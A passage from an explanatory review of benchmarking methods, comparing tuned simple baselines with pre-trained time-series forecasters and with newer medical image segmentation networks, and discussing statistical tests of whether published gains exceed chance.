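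Xu and colleagues tried a much older method. Autoregression predicts the next value from the previous p values, called lags:

$$y_t=c+\sum_{i=1}^{p}\varphi_i\,y_{t-i}+\varepsilon_t$$

Here c and the φ values are weights fitted to the data, and ε is the random error. Autoregression had a poor reputation on the standard forecasting tasks because of an earlier test of Auto-ARIMA, a program that chooses p automatically and adds further terms. That test allowed at most five lags. With hourly data, the model could use only the previous five hours, which excluded the value from the same time the day before, while the pre-trained models in the comparison often used 512 steps. Longer windows make the full ARIMA model slow to fit, which helps explain why no one had tried them.

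Xu and colleagues made it practical by dropping the moving-average terms, which model how past errors carry over, and running the rest on a graphics card. Their program first uses a statistical test to decide whether to forecast the values or the changes between them. It then chooses the number of lags, usually up to 512, with the Bayesian information criterion:

$$\text{BIC}=k\ln n-2\ln \hat{L}$$

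Here k is the number of fitted weights, n is the number of observations and L̂ measures how well the model fits the training data. The program selects the model with the lowest value, so an extra lag must improve the fit enough to offset the penalty for adding a weight. With 10,000 observations, it must raise ln L̂ by at least 4.6. Finally, the program fits the weights to all the series in a dataset together.

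The tuned autoregression matched or beat every open pre-trained forecaster in the comparison, with at least 10,000 times fewer parameters and less data. Xu and colleagues found that longer look-back windows were critical to this result. An autoregression still forecasts one step at a time, so its errors can still accumulate. Short windows may therefore have hurt the old baselines at least as much as the accumulating errors that Zeng and colleagues blamed.

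*Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, makes a similar case about GIFT-Eval and benchmarks like it. A carefully tuned plain linear regression beat iTransformer and Chronos Base, a popular pre-trained model. The paper argues that such benchmarks need stronger baselines and more data with non-linear patterns, because current benchmarks may hide real progress by pre-trained models.

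Both studies tested models that newer ones have since replaced. In the GIFT-Eval table by Chen and Wang described earlier, Chronos-2 has a very large lead over Auto-ARIMA, but the table doesn't include a carefully tuned linear regression. If its Auto-ARIMA also considered only a few lags, the lead is a poor guide to how a well-tuned simple model would do.

### WhatIf-Bench and the newest pre-trained models

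More recent evidence favours the pre-trained models. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, October 2026) tests forecasts that depend on outside drivers, or covariates. It takes 100 series from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks, and adds known effects of up to five covariates. In each task, the forecaster sees a history in which the covariates changed several times and must predict what happens when they change again. The covariates return to values from the history in "Replay" tasks and go beyond those values in "Novel" tasks.

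The benchmark has 37,665 such tasks. A skill score of 60% means that a model's error is 60% lower than the error from repeating the last value. The simple baselines were linear regression, ridge regression and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. In their basic form, they predicted each step only from the covariates at that step, without using the target's past values.

Ashok and colleagues then tuned them, trying 34 variants in all. They added recent values of the target, earlier covariate values and the distance to the forecast step. Skill rose by 7 to 9 percentage points:

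| Model | Skill, quantile loss | Skill, absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (language model) | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| t0-gamma | 64.5% | 58.4% |
| TimesFM-3 | 61.6% | 54.5% |
| TS-ICL | 61.3% | 55.3% |
| Timestral | 59.2% | 52.7% |
| XGBoost, tuned | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| Chronos-2 | 50.8% | 42.0% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 50.8% | 42.3% |
| TiRex-2 | 46.7% | 36.5% |
| XGBoost, basic | 42.9% | 42.9% |
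| Linear regression, tuned | 32.9% | 32.9% |
| Linear regression, basic | 26.2% | 26.2% |

On quantile loss, the benchmark's main measure, tuned XGBoost only matches Chronos-2 and TabPFN-3.5 and stays 8 to 13 points behind the four best pre-trained forecasters. Ashok and colleagues chose the best baseline variants by their scores on the test tasks, which favours the baselines, and they say the chosen variants are not valid baselines for that reason. The advantage is probably small with so many tasks, but because it favours XGBoost, luck in selection can't explain why XGBoost lost.

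The choice of error measure matters more. Quantile loss rewards a realistic range, but the regressions give only a single number. For a single number, quantile loss reduces to absolute error, so the tuned versions must have the same skill in both columns, as the basic versions do. On absolute error, tuned XGBoost is almost ten points ahead of Chronos-2 and only three behind TimesFM-3. Much of the apparent gap therefore comes from the pre-trained models' ability to forecast a range. That helps someone who needs a range, but a simple model could also produce one, for example from its past errors.

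The averages also hide large differences between systems. On the data-centre tasks, basic XGBoost had a skill of 58.2%, about the same as t0-gamma's 58.6% and better than TimesFM-3's 56.0%. On the water networks, its skill was only 4.6%, compared with 59.1% for t0-gamma.

The pre-trained models have their clearest lead on Novel tasks. Tuned XGBoost scored 72.2% on Replay, ahead of several of them, but 15.8% on Novel, behind all of them. This is partly because decision trees predict averages of the examples they were trained on, so they can't extrapolate when a covariate reaches new extremes. Linear regression can extrapolate, but only along a straight line, and many of the added effects are curved. With five covariates changing at once, the skill of basic linear regression on Novel tasks fell to −50%, while t0-gamma's was 27%. The 34 variants did not include a regression on logarithms, which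 might suit effects that multiply the target, and the search did not tune XGBoost's learning rate or tree depth. The results therefore show that the best pre-trained forecasters beat lightly tuned standard regressions at this task, but a specialist might still be able to build a simple model that does much better.

Speed may still determine which model people use in practice. XGBoost and most of the pre-trained forecasters took less than half a second per series, while Claude Opus 4.8 took about four and a half minutes.

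Pre-trained models also carry a risk of leakage, because they learn from large collections of public series that may include the data researchers later use to test them. Electricity and Traffic, for example, have been public for years. A regression fitted to the training part of one dataset can't benefit from this overlap, so a leak would inflate the pre-trained model's gain. Ashok and colleagues note that recent benchmarks such as GIFT-Eval aim for test sets without leaks. WhatIf-Bench largely avoids the problem because its developers added the covariate effects themselves, so the resulting series are unlikely to appear in anyone's training data. Memorisation is therefore a poor explanation for the lead of t0-gamma and TimesFM-3 on its tasks.

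## Re-running segmentation models in one framework

In medical segmentation, the equivalent of the well-tuned linear regression is a plain U-Net with carefully chosen settings. The U-Net is a convolutional network from 2015. Its first half (the encoder) shrinks the image in steps to identify what it contains, and its second half enlarges the result to mark where those things are. Shortcuts between the halves carry the fine detail across. Researchers have since published thousands of variants, usually reporting that theirs perform better.

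### What nnU-Net configures

Running a U-Net on a new dataset requires choosing how to rescale the scans, how large a block of each scan to process at once, and how deep to make the network, among other settings. Isensee, Petersen and colleagues (2018), in *nnU-Net*, suspected that researchers often chose these settings badly when the U-Net was only their baseline. It is easy to find an addition that improves a badly configured network. In the paper's preliminary experiments, recently proposed additions no longer helped once the U-Net was fully optimised.

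They therefore kept the U-Net almost unchanged and wrote rules for everything around it. (The name stands for "no new net".) The software reads the training data and makes these choices without help:

| Choice | Rule in the 2018 version |
| --- | --- |
| Resolution | Resample every scan to the dataset's median voxel spacing |
| Block size | Start from 128 × 128 × 128 voxels, two blocks per batch, and fit the shape to the typical scan |
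| Depth | Keep halving each axis until about 8 voxels remain, at most five times |
| Brightness | Rescale CT scans with statistics from the whole dataset, and other scans one by one |
| Two stages | If a scan is much larger than a block, outline a coarse copy first and refine it with a second network |
| Clean-up | If a structure is always in one piece in the training labels, keep only the largest predicted piece |
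| Final model | Use whichever network or pair of networks did best in cross-validation |

For example, scans of the hippocampus, a small part of the brain, typically measure only 36 × 50 × 35 voxels. The software processes them in blocks of 40 × 56 × 40 voxels, with nine blocks in a batch.

Isensee, Petersen and colleagues entered nnU-Net in the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a contest with ten datasets that allowed no manual adjustment between them. nnU-Net used no new type of layer, yet when they submitted their paper it had the highest Dice score on every structure in the first seven tasks except one brain tumour label. The configuration also made a large difference in cross-validation. On lung tumours, the full-resolution 3D network scored 55.9%, and adding the coarse first stage raised this to 66.9%, an 11-point gain that few papers on new architectures match.

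After 2018, researchers could run a strong baseline on a new dataset without being good at tuning, but many papers still compared their models with a hand-configured U-Net.

### Nineteen configurations on six datasets

*nnU-Net Revisited* (2024) describes four common pitfalls. Researchers combine their new idea with something else that raises the score, such as pre-training, extra data, a larger network or an average over 20 networks. They use badly configured baselines. They test on too few datasets, or on unsuitable ones. They also report results inconsistently, for example on their own small test split or for only some of the organs.

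Isensee and colleagues re-ran the field's best-known models while trying to avoid all four. They tested 19 configurations on six datasets, with the same five folds for every method and a single 40 GB graphics card per training run. This limit excluded the largest version of STU-Net, a family of scaled-up U-Nets. They trained every model from scratch except one, whose framework loads pre-trained weights by default. They used each method's own automatic configuration or published settings and did not search for better ones.

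This takes 570 training runs. At the training times they list, that comes to roughly 21,000 hours, or 2.4 years on one card, which helps explain why such studies are rare. These are the Dice scores, in percent, for 11 of the configurations:

| Model | BTCV | ACDC | LiTS | BraTS | KiTS | AMOS | Hours per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nnU-Net, original | 83.08 | 91.54 | 80.09 | 91.24 | 86.04 | 88.64 | 9 |
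| ResEnc M (nnU-Net) | 83.31 | 91.99 | 80.75 | 91.26 | 86.79 | 88.77 | 12 |
| ResEnc L (nnU-Net) | 83.35 | 91.69 | 81.60 | 91.13 | 88.17 | 89.41 | 35 |
| ResEnc XL (nnU-Net) | 83.28 | 91.48 | 81.19 | 91.18 | 88.67 | 89.68 | 66 |
| MedNeXt (k3) | 84.70 | 92.65 | 82.14 | 91.35 | 88.25 | 89.62 | 68 |
| MedNeXt (k5) | 85.04 | 92.62 | 82.34 | 91.50 | 87.74 | 89.73 | 233 |
| CoTr | 81.95 | 90.56 | 79.10 | 90.73 | 84.59 | 88.02 | 18 |
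| SwinUNETR V2 | 80.85 | 92.01 | 77.85 | 90.74 | 84.14 | 86.24 | 15 |
| SwinUNETR | 78.89 | 91.29 | 76.50 | 90.68 | 81.27 | 83.81 | 15 |
| nnFormer | 80.86 | 92.40 | 77.40 | 90.22 | 75.85 | 81.55 | 8 |
| SegResNet in Auto3DSeg | 80.69 | 90.69 | 79.28 | 90.79 | 81.11 | 87.27 | 22 |

AMOS and BTCV cover abdominal organs, ACDC the heart, LiTS the liver and its tumours, and BraTS brain tumours. The ResEnc models are U-Nets with residual connections in the encoder, in three sizes. MedNeXt is also convolutional but uses design ideas from Transformers, and k3 and k5 refer to two filter sizes. CoTr, nnFormer and both versions of SwinUNETR contain Transformer layers.

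Averaged over the six datasets, the original nnU-Net scores 86.8, the best Transformer (CoTr) 85.8 and nnFormer 83.0. The gap is widest on KiTS, where nnFormer trails the original by ten points. nnFormer and SwinUNETR V2 both beat the original nnU-Net on the heart scans, so Isensee and colleagues' statement that the Transformers fail to match it is true on average but not on every dataset.

### U-Mamba with the Mamba layers switched off

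U-Mamba, published in January 2024, adds Mamba layers to a U-Net. A Mamba layer reads the image as one long sequence and carries a running summary along it, so that distant parts can influence each other at a lower computing cost than with attention. U-Mamba's developers had reported gains over nnU-Net, but their U-Net also had residual connections, which the original nnU-Net lacks. They had not tested their network without the Mamba layers, so Isensee and colleagues did:

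| Network | BTCV | ACDC | LiTS | BraTS | KiTS | AMOS | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nnU-Net, original | 83.08 | 91.54 | 80.09 | 91.24 | 86.04 | 88.64 | 9 |
| U-Mamba's network, no Mamba | 83.69 | 91.89 | 80.57 | 91.26 | 85.98 | 89.04 | 24 |
| Mamba at the deepest level only | 83.51 | 91.79 | 80.40 | 91.26 | 86.22 | 89.13 | 24 |
| Mamba throughout the encoder | 82.41 | 91.22 | 80.27 | 90.91 | 86.34 | 88.38 | 47 |

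Adding Mamba layers at the deepest level changed the score by at most 0.24 points on any dataset and lowered it by 0.02 on average. Using them throughout the encoder lowered the score on five of the six datasets and doubled the training time. Comparing only the first and third rows would have made U-Mamba look better on five datasets and equal to within 0.02 points on the sixth. The residual U-Net without Mamba shows the same gain, so Isensee and colleagues attribute the published improvement to the residual U-Net. Even that gain is small here, averaging 0.3 points, and the network takes more than twice as long to train.

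In *Primus*, Wald, Roy and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to nine well-known segmentation networks that contain Transformer layers, replacing the Transformer blocks with a step that passes its input on unchanged. Four of the networks improved, including CoTr and TransUNet, the source of the popular BTCV split, and two more lost less than 3%. One reason is that many of these networks contain a lot of convolution. In CoTr, 78% of the parameters lie outside the Transformer blocks, about as many as in a whole nnU-Net. UNETR, nnFormer and SwinUNet depended on their Transformers, but they were among the weakest models in the comparison.

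More training data made little difference. Wald, Roy and colleagues trained each network with and without its Transformer on up to 1,000 CT scans. In four of the nine networks, the Transformer became more useful as the data grew. CoTr was the only network to overtake the plain U-Net, and it did so only with the larger training sets.

### The gains that survive

Some newer models do beat the original nnU-Net. On KiTS, ResEnc L gains 2.1 points, ResEnc XL 2.6 and the smaller-filter MedNeXt 2.2. They take about four, seven and eight times as long to train as the original. The larger-filter MedNeXt takes 26 times as long as the original and does slightly worse on KiTS than the smaller-filter version. Larger models help most on KiTS and AMOS, and hardly at all on BTCV and BraTS. Isensee and colleagues conclude that a large new model should have to beat a U-Net of similar size, and they released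 the ResEnc models for that comparison.

MedNeXt has the best score on five of the six datasets, but part of its lead comes from how it rescales the scans rather than from its architecture. By default, nnU-Net rescaled the heart scans to voxels 5 mm thick and 1.56 mm wide, while MedNeXt used 1 mm cubes. When Isensee and colleagues used 1 mm cubes for ResEnc L as well, MedNeXt's lead over it shrank from 0.96 to 0.01 points on ACDC, from 0.22 to 0.02 on AMOS and from 1.35 to 0.69 on BTCV.

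A later re-run fits this explanation. In *MedNeXt-v2*, Roy, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2025) trained nine networks from scratch on BTCV, AMOS, KiTS and ACDC, using equal-sided voxels for all of them. MedNeXt led ResEnc L by an average of only 0.12 points, compared with 0.65 on the same datasets in the 2024 study, although the re-run used one split instead of five folds. The original nnU-Net scored 87.20, MedNeXt 87.74 and MedNeXt-v2 88.03. The gain over the 2018 design is therefore probably real, but it is less than one point.

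### Which datasets can separate methods

A dataset is a poor basis for a comparison if the scores are very noisy or if every method scores the same. Isensee and colleagues combine the two problems in one ratio:

$$\text{suitability}=\frac{\text{standard deviation of the methods' average scores}}{\text{typical standard deviation of one method's scores across the five folds}}$$

The second row of numbers below leaves out the three models run in Auto3DSeg, the competing framework:

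| | BTCV | BraTS | LiTS | ACDC | KiTS | AMOS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio, all 19 configurations | 0.94 | 1.27 | 1.32 | 3.57 | 4.35 | 4.74 |
| Ratio without Auto3DSeg | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 1.02 | 1.63 | 4.77 |

BTCV is too noisy to compare methods reliably. With six patients per fold, a method's score varies by 2.4 points from fold to fold, slightly more than the methods differ from each other. BraTS has little noise (0.66 points), but nearly every method scores between 90 and 91.5, so there is little difference to measure. Yet in several papers that claim a better model, one of these two datasets provides at least half of the evidence.

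Isensee and colleagues recommend KiTS, AMOS and ACDC. The second row of the table, from their appendix, weakens the case for ACDC. Two of the Auto3DSeg models scored about 83 on ACDC and every other configuration scored more than 90, so its high ratio mostly reflects those two low scores. Only AMOS does equally well without those two models.

A more basic limitation of the ratio is that scores vary between folds largely because some folds contain harder patients, who are equally hard for every method. Suppose method A scores 78, 80, 82, 84 and 86 on the five folds, and method B scores exactly one point more on each. The fold scores have a standard deviation of 3.2, so the ratio would be low even though B wins on every fold. A low ratio is therefore a good reason to distrust a comparison across different splits, like those discussed earlier, but a weaker reason to distrust one on identical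 folds.

### Objections to the study

An earlier section discussed the worry that nnU-Net's own developers ran most of the rival models inside nnU-Net. PrimusV2, a Transformer that Wald, Roy and colleagues developed within the framework, averages 81.4 over nine datasets, compared with 80.7 for the original nnU-Net, 81.5 for ResEnc L and 81.7 for MedNeXt. Its Transformer blocks matter, because removing them lowered the score by five points on the four datasets used for development. So the framework doesn't prevent a Transformer from doing well. But this one came from the same research group, which could adapt its design to the framework over many experiments.

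Using default settings is a more serious problem. On one fold of KiTS, Auto3DSeg's SegResNet scored 83.7 with its defaults. With the tutorial's changes and the extra computing power mentioned earlier, it scored 87.8, above the original nnU-Net's 86.3. This took about 247 GPU hours, compared with 9 for the original nnU-Net, and ResEnc M scored 87.9 in 11 hours. nnU-Net is still the better choice when computing time is limited, but the default settings understated SegResNet's score by about four points.

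SwinUNETR may have been affected in the same way. On KiTS, it scored 81.3 in *nnU-Net Revisited*, 75.1 in *Primus* and 85.1 in *MedNeXt-v2*, all from the same group, while the original nnU-Net scored 86.0, 86.0 and 87.7. The studies used different folds and voxel sizes, but those differences affected nnU-Net far less. SwinUNETR scored lower all three times, though the gap ranged from 2.6 to 10.9 points, so it is a poor measure of how much worse SwinUNETR is.

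The conference that accepted the paper also published its reviews. One reviewer wanted to reject it because the pitfalls were already well known, and another because it proposed no new method. Isensee and colleagues replied that the second complaint was an example of the field's bias towards novelty. The second reviewer also pointed out that the study included no thin, tubular structures such as blood vessels and no diffusion models (networks that build up the outline by gradually removing noise). The published reply doesn't address either point. A third reviewer, who strongly supported the paper, suspected that Transformers would do better after pre-training on a large dataset. The paper limits its conclusion to models trained from scratch on datasets of this size.

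### Nineteen algorithms trained by their inventors

Bassi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Touchstone Benchmark*, dealt with the problem of unequal effort differently. They invited the inventors of 19 algorithms to train their own models on the same 5,195 CT scans from 76 hospitals. A team at Johns Hopkins University then tested the models on 5,160 private scans from its own hospital, which had supplied no training data, and on 743 public scans from Switzerland. The task was to outline nine abdominal structures:

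| Model | Johns Hopkins | Swiss scans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| U-Net in nnU-Net | 88.9 | 82.3 |
| ResEnc L | 88.8 | 82.7 |
| MedNeXt | 89.2 | 80.9 |
| STU-Net L | 89.0 | 83.0 |
| MedFormer | 89.0 | 80.0 |
| Swin UNETR | 84.8 | 55.8 |
| UNETR | 83.3 | 46.8 |
| ResEnc L, corrected training labels | 89.5 | 84.5 |

On the Johns Hopkins scans, the plain U-Net is within 0.3 points of the best newer model, and it processes scans more than three times as fast as MedNeXt. Swin UNETR is four points behind, even though its inventors chose the settings and it had far more training data than in the 2024 study. MedFormer, which mixes convolution with attention, does as well as the best convolutional networks on the Johns Hopkins scans. The one diffusion model, Diff-UNet, was among the best on the kidneys, but it beat the U-Net by only about 0.1 points.

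Correcting the training labels helped more than any change of architecture. The public training data followed inconsistent standards for the aorta, and Bassi and colleagues found errors in 32% of its labels. After they reduced the error rate to 5%, ResEnc L's score on the aorta rose from 81.4 to 88.0 at Johns Hopkins.

Several nnU-Net developers took part in Touchstone and co-authored the paper, so it isn't fully independent. But they had no access to the Johns Hopkins scans and didn't run their rivals' models. Touchstone is therefore the best evidence that the U-Net's strength doesn't depend on who runs the comparison. However, its targets don't include tumours, where larger networks gained most in the 2024 study.

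### What pre-training changes

The third reviewer was partly right. Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2024), in *An OpenMind for 3D medical vision self-supervised learning*, pre-trained two networks on 114,000 unlabelled head-and-neck scans, using several methods. They then trained each network further on 12 labelled datasets. These are the average Dice scores (nnU-Net counts 250 batches as one epoch):

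| Training | ResEnc L | Primus-M (Transformer) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From scratch, 150 epochs | 68.4 | 63.6 |
| From scratch, 1,000 epochs | 70.5 | 67.0 |
| Masked autoencoder, then 150 epochs | 70.9 | 70.4 |
| VoCo, then 150 epochs | 68.5 | 57.6 |

Pre-training with a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of a scan, raised the Transformer's score by 3.4 points over long training from scratch and brought it almost level with the convolutional network, ResEnc L. ResEnc L itself gained only 0.4 points, though with much shorter training on the labelled data. VoCo, which learns by comparing different parts of scans, did not help ResEnc L and left the Transformer six points worse than with no pre-training. Readers therefore can't assume that pre-training helped a model just because a paper describes it as "pre-trained".

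Isensee and colleagues report a similar result in their appendix. STU-Net L improved from 85.8 to 88.3 on KiTS after pre-training on a large labelled CT dataset, a gain about as large as that of the biggest ResEnc model. It gained only 0.1 on AMOS.

*Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), from a group outside the nnU-Net team, tested many of these pre-trained models. It compared 23 models on 14 tasks, nine of them in segmentation. In five pairs with the same pre-training method and data, ResEnc L beat the Transformer Primus-M in 35 of 45 segmentation comparisons. But seven different models came first across the nine segmentation tasks, and none was in the top three on more than four. A Transformer was best on the kidney task and on the arteries at the base of the brain, which are the kind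 of thin structures that the reviewer had found lacking in the 2024 study. Because many of the models came from the OpenMind project, the selection of models was not independent, although the testing was. One of the two private heart datasets also had missing labels, which the team treated as empty.

Papers introducing new pre-trained models have often made weak comparisons too. Roy and colleagues looked at 11 papers on large-scale pre-training with labelled scans. In nine, the researchers chose their network without first comparing designs on smaller datasets. Only four papers compared the resulting model with other pre-trained models.

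### Flat images and unfamiliar hospitals

All of these studies used three-dimensional scans. For two-dimensional images such as skin photographs, ultrasound and single slices, the largest re-run is by Tang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *U-Bench*. They trained 100 variants of the U-Net on 20 datasets and tested them on those and, without further training, on eight datasets from other sources. They measured the intersection over union, which divides the overlap of two regions by their combined area and is stricter than Dice. (A Dice score of 0.90 corresponds to 0.82.)

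On the familiar datasets, more than 80% of the variants showed no statistically significant gain over the U-Net, which ranked 25th. The best performance each year rose by only 1 to 2% over a decade. It rose by more than 3% on the unfamiliar datasets, where the U-Net fell to 72nd. Most researchers would have missed this difference, because 84% of the 100 papers that introduced the variants did not test them on unfamiliar datasets.

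Tang, Dong and colleagues suggest that newer designs generalise better because they relate distant parts of an image. Their protocol can't establish this, because they loaded pre-trained weights for every variant that had them. Those weights may account for part of the gain on unfamiliar data, a problem that Isensee and colleagues put first on their list of pitfalls. The baseline was a standard U-Net with images shrunk to 256 × 256 pixels, so the study doesn't show how a fully configured nnU-Net would have ranked.

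A smaller study from November 2026 used stronger baselines. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, adapted DINOv2, a Transformer pre-trained on 142 million unlabelled photographs, to colonoscopy, breast ultrasound and skin images. They compared it with two U-Nets that followed nnU-Net's training recipe and had their own tuning. With all the training data, DINOv2 was no more accurate than the U-Nets on images from the same source and missed small lesions more often, but it had the higher Dice score on all eight outside datasets. Kutlusan and Li point out that one of the eight consists of images that also appear in another and two of the skin datasets come from the same archive as the training images, so the eight datasets provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

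Both studies indicate that tests on data similar to the training data can hide a real advantage. In the Johns Hopkins test, however, the plain U-Net did very well on data from a hospital it had not seen in training, possibly because it had been trained on data from 76 others. Pre-training on photographs may also help more with colonoscopy and skin images, which are photographs, than with CT.

### nnU-Net as a baseline in 2026

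Some recent papers leave nnU-Net out or restrict it. *GALA-3D* (2026), which presents a pre-training method for 3D scans, excludes it because it changes the architecture, preprocessing and training recipe all at once, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of pre-training. This is a sound reason, and the paper includes a control that shares the new method's network and data. But a hospital choosing software would still want to know whether the new model beats nnU-Net. Wald, Ulrich and colleagues answered both questions by putting the pre-trained networks inside nnU-Net and reporting the version trained from scratch next to them.

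*M-Net* (2026) restricts its nnU-Net baseline to two-dimensional mode because the new model also works on single slices. (This is not the MNet that Odendaal and Bajic replicated.) The restriction tests which slice-based model is better, but it can weaken nnU-Net a lot, since nnU-Net would otherwise test both 2D and 3D networks and keep the better one. In the 2018 cross-validation, the 2D network scored 35.4 on pancreatic tumours and the two-stage 3D version scored 52.1. On the prostate, where the slices are thick, the 2D network was slightly better than the 3D one.

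## Could the gain be chance? Statistical analysis of published results

Joint re-runs can take thousands of computing hours, and nobody will ever re-run most published models. A reader with only the published table can still check whether the gain is larger than chance would produce.

The largest check of this kind in medical imaging is *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, the 2025 survey mentioned earlier. It covers 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a selective conference on medical image computing. Of these, 221 are about segmentation and 126 about classification, where a model assigns a whole image to a category such as benign or malignant. Two researchers read each paper independently, and two others helped settle disagreements.

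More than 80% of the papers claim that the new method outperforms earlier ones, but only 10% of the segmentation papers and 13% of the classification papers test whether the difference is statistically significant. In the segmentation papers, the median gap between the best and second-best method is 0.01 in Dice score. The median test set has 62 images, and a quarter of the papers with a test set use 25 images or fewer.

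### The probability that the winner is no better

The survey team had no scores for individual images, so they worked from the published averages. Suppose models A and B outline the same n scans, and A's mean Dice score is higher by Δ. If every true difference was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that A is really no better than B is

$$P=F_{n-1}\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\Delta}{s_d}\right),\qquad s_d=\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2-2\,r\,s_A s_B}$$

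Here s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of each model's Dice scores across the scans, and r is the correlation between their scores. F is the cumulative distribution function of Student's t, a bell curve with slightly heavy tails, with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The paper's supplement derives the formula from Bayes' rule, assuming normally distributed scores. P equals the one-sided p-value of a paired t-test, but it is the probability that A is no better, given the gap, whereas the p-value is the probability of seeing a gap this large if A is no better.

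The correlation matters because some scans are hard for every model. If both models do badly on the same blurry scan, that scan has little effect on the difference between them. The standard deviation of the scan-by-scan differences, s_d, shrinks as the correlation rises.

As an example, take a gain of 0.01 on 62 scans, a standard deviation of 0.15 for each model and a correlation of 0.8:

$$s_d=0.15\sqrt{2(1-0.8)}\approx 0.095,\qquad \frac{\sqrt{62}\times 0.01}{0.095}\approx 0.83,\qquad P\approx 0.20$$

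There is about a 20% chance that the new model is no better. With ten times as many scans, the chance falls to 0.4%. These are the results for other correlations:

| Correlation | P with 62 scans | P with 620 scans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 36% | 12% |
| 0.44 | 31% | 6% |
| 0.67 | 26% | 2% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 0.95 | 5% | under 0.001% |

Papers almost never report the correlation, so the survey team estimated it from the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, where 19 models segmented the same test scans. The median correlation was 0.67, with quartiles of 0.44 and 0.82.

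They could apply the formula to 131 of the segmentation papers, those with a separate test set and all the necessary numbers. The probability of a false claim exceeded 5% in 53% of these papers and 30% in a quarter of them. It can't exceed 50%, because A did score higher. Among 43 classification papers, the probability exceeded 5% in 86% and 30% in 58%. Classification needs more images because each one is either right or wrong, while a Dice score draws on thousands of pixels or voxels.

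### How many claims are false

The survey's 53% is the share of papers with more than a 5% probability that the winner is no better than the runner-up, not the share of false claims. That probability is between 30% and 50% for a quarter of the papers, between 5% and 30% for another 28%, and at most 5% for the remaining 47%. The expected share of false claims from the choice of test images alone is therefore at least 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.28 × 0.05, or 9%, and at most 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.28 × 0.30 + 0.47 × 0.05, or 23%.

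The 5% threshold is only a convention. A two-sided test at the 5% level would require a probability below 2.5%, so more papers would fail it. The survey team repeated the analysis with other thresholds and with both quartiles of the correlation, and considers its conclusion robust.

A more serious worry is that the analysis uses the same correlation for every paper. Many new models are modified versions of their baseline, trained with the same code, so the two probably fail on the same patients more often than two unrelated contest entries do. With a correlation of 0.95, the gain in the example would be borderline instead of doubtful. On the other hand, the formula does not account for selective reporting. If researchers tried 20 versions of their model and reported the one with the best test score, the true probability of a false claim is higher than the formula gives.

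### Confidence intervals from published averages

The formula also needs standard deviations, which many papers leave out. The same group had developed a substitute a year earlier. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, in *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024), noticed that a model's standard deviation across scans depends closely on its mean Dice score m. With both in percent, they fitted this curve to the Decathlon results:

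$$\ln(\text{SD})=2.0310+0.0726\,m-0.0008\,m^2$$

At a mean of 80%, the standard deviation is about 15 points, as in the example above. At 90%, it is about 8 points, because scores near the maximum have less room to vary.

A 95% confidence interval for a model's mean score is therefore the mean plus or minus about two standard deviations divided by √n. In the example, the margin is ±0.038. Intervals built this way contain the true mean about 95% of the time.

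Of the 221 segmentation papers, 55% reported no measure of variability and only one reported confidence intervals. Christodoulou and colleagues could reconstruct intervals for 77 papers. The median width was 0.03, three times the median gap between the two best methods. In 65% of the papers, the second-best method's mean was inside the best method's interval.

The last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because an interval around one model's mean doesn't account for the correlation between the two models' scores. With a correlation of 0.95, a gain of 0.02 in the example would lie well inside the ±0.038 interval, yet the chance that the new model is no better would be below 0.1%. Christodoulou and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether a mean score can be trusted is different from deciding which of two methods is better.

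They checked their curve against 56 earlier MICCAI challenges and report a median error of 0.0024 in the width of the interval. The median should lie between the quartiles, but the printed quartiles are 0.0097 and 0.0422, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong. If the upper quartile is right, a quarter of the widths were off by more than 0.04. In that case, the method is better for describing a whole field than for judging a single paper.

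The median confidence interval width of 0.03 suggests that the worked example is noisier than a typical paper. With 62 scans, that width implies a standard deviation of about 0.06. A gain of 0.01 would then have a 5% chance of being a false claim, assuming the survey's correlation of 0.67. This fits the finding that about half the papers fall on each side of the 5% threshold.

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested how well such intervals work by drawing thousands of artificial test sets from the results of 19 models on 12 segmentation tasks. They found that getting a 95% interval down to a width of 0.1 typically takes about 50 scans, and 0.05 takes about 250. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the number of scans, a width of 0.01 would take roughly 6,000. Comparing two models can take far fewer scans if researchers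 publish each model's score on every scan, because others can then analyze the differences between the paired scores directly.

### Different patients and different seeds

All these calculations treat the trained models as fixed, so they measure sampling noise, which comes from the choice of patients in the test set, but not the variation between seeds. Kutlusan and Li did no significance tests on models they had trained only once, because the p-value would describe variation between images, not between runs.

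*Efficient Dermoscopic Lesion Segmentation* (Liu and Xu, 2026) presents a new network that outlines skin lesions. In the main comparison, it had a Dice score of 0.9041, against 0.9020 for a U-Net. Liu and Xu then retrained both networks, along with a U-Net with attention, using three seeds. The new network's average lead over the U-Net was 0.0010, about the same as the standard deviation between seeds (0.0005 to 0.0011). With one of the seeds, it scored lowest of the three networks.

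To measure the sampling noise, they averaged each image's score over the seeds and repeatedly drew new sets of 400 images from the original 400, allowing repeats. This paired bootstrap gave a 95% interval for the lead of −0.0054 to 0.0070. Sampling noise was therefore the larger problem, and extra seeds alone could not have established the gain. Based on the interval's width, a lead of 0.001 would need about 11,000 test images to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. Liu and Xu report that the lead is not significant. The network's leads over three weaker models, including 0.0126 over TransUNet, exceed the variation between seeds.

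Their results also allow a rough check on the survey's assumed correlation. The reported standard deviation of 0.108 between images, combined with the bootstrap interval, implies a correlation of about 0.83 between the new network and the U-Net. This is close to the survey's upper quartile, as expected for two similar networks trained in the same way, although averaging over seeds also raises the correlation a little.

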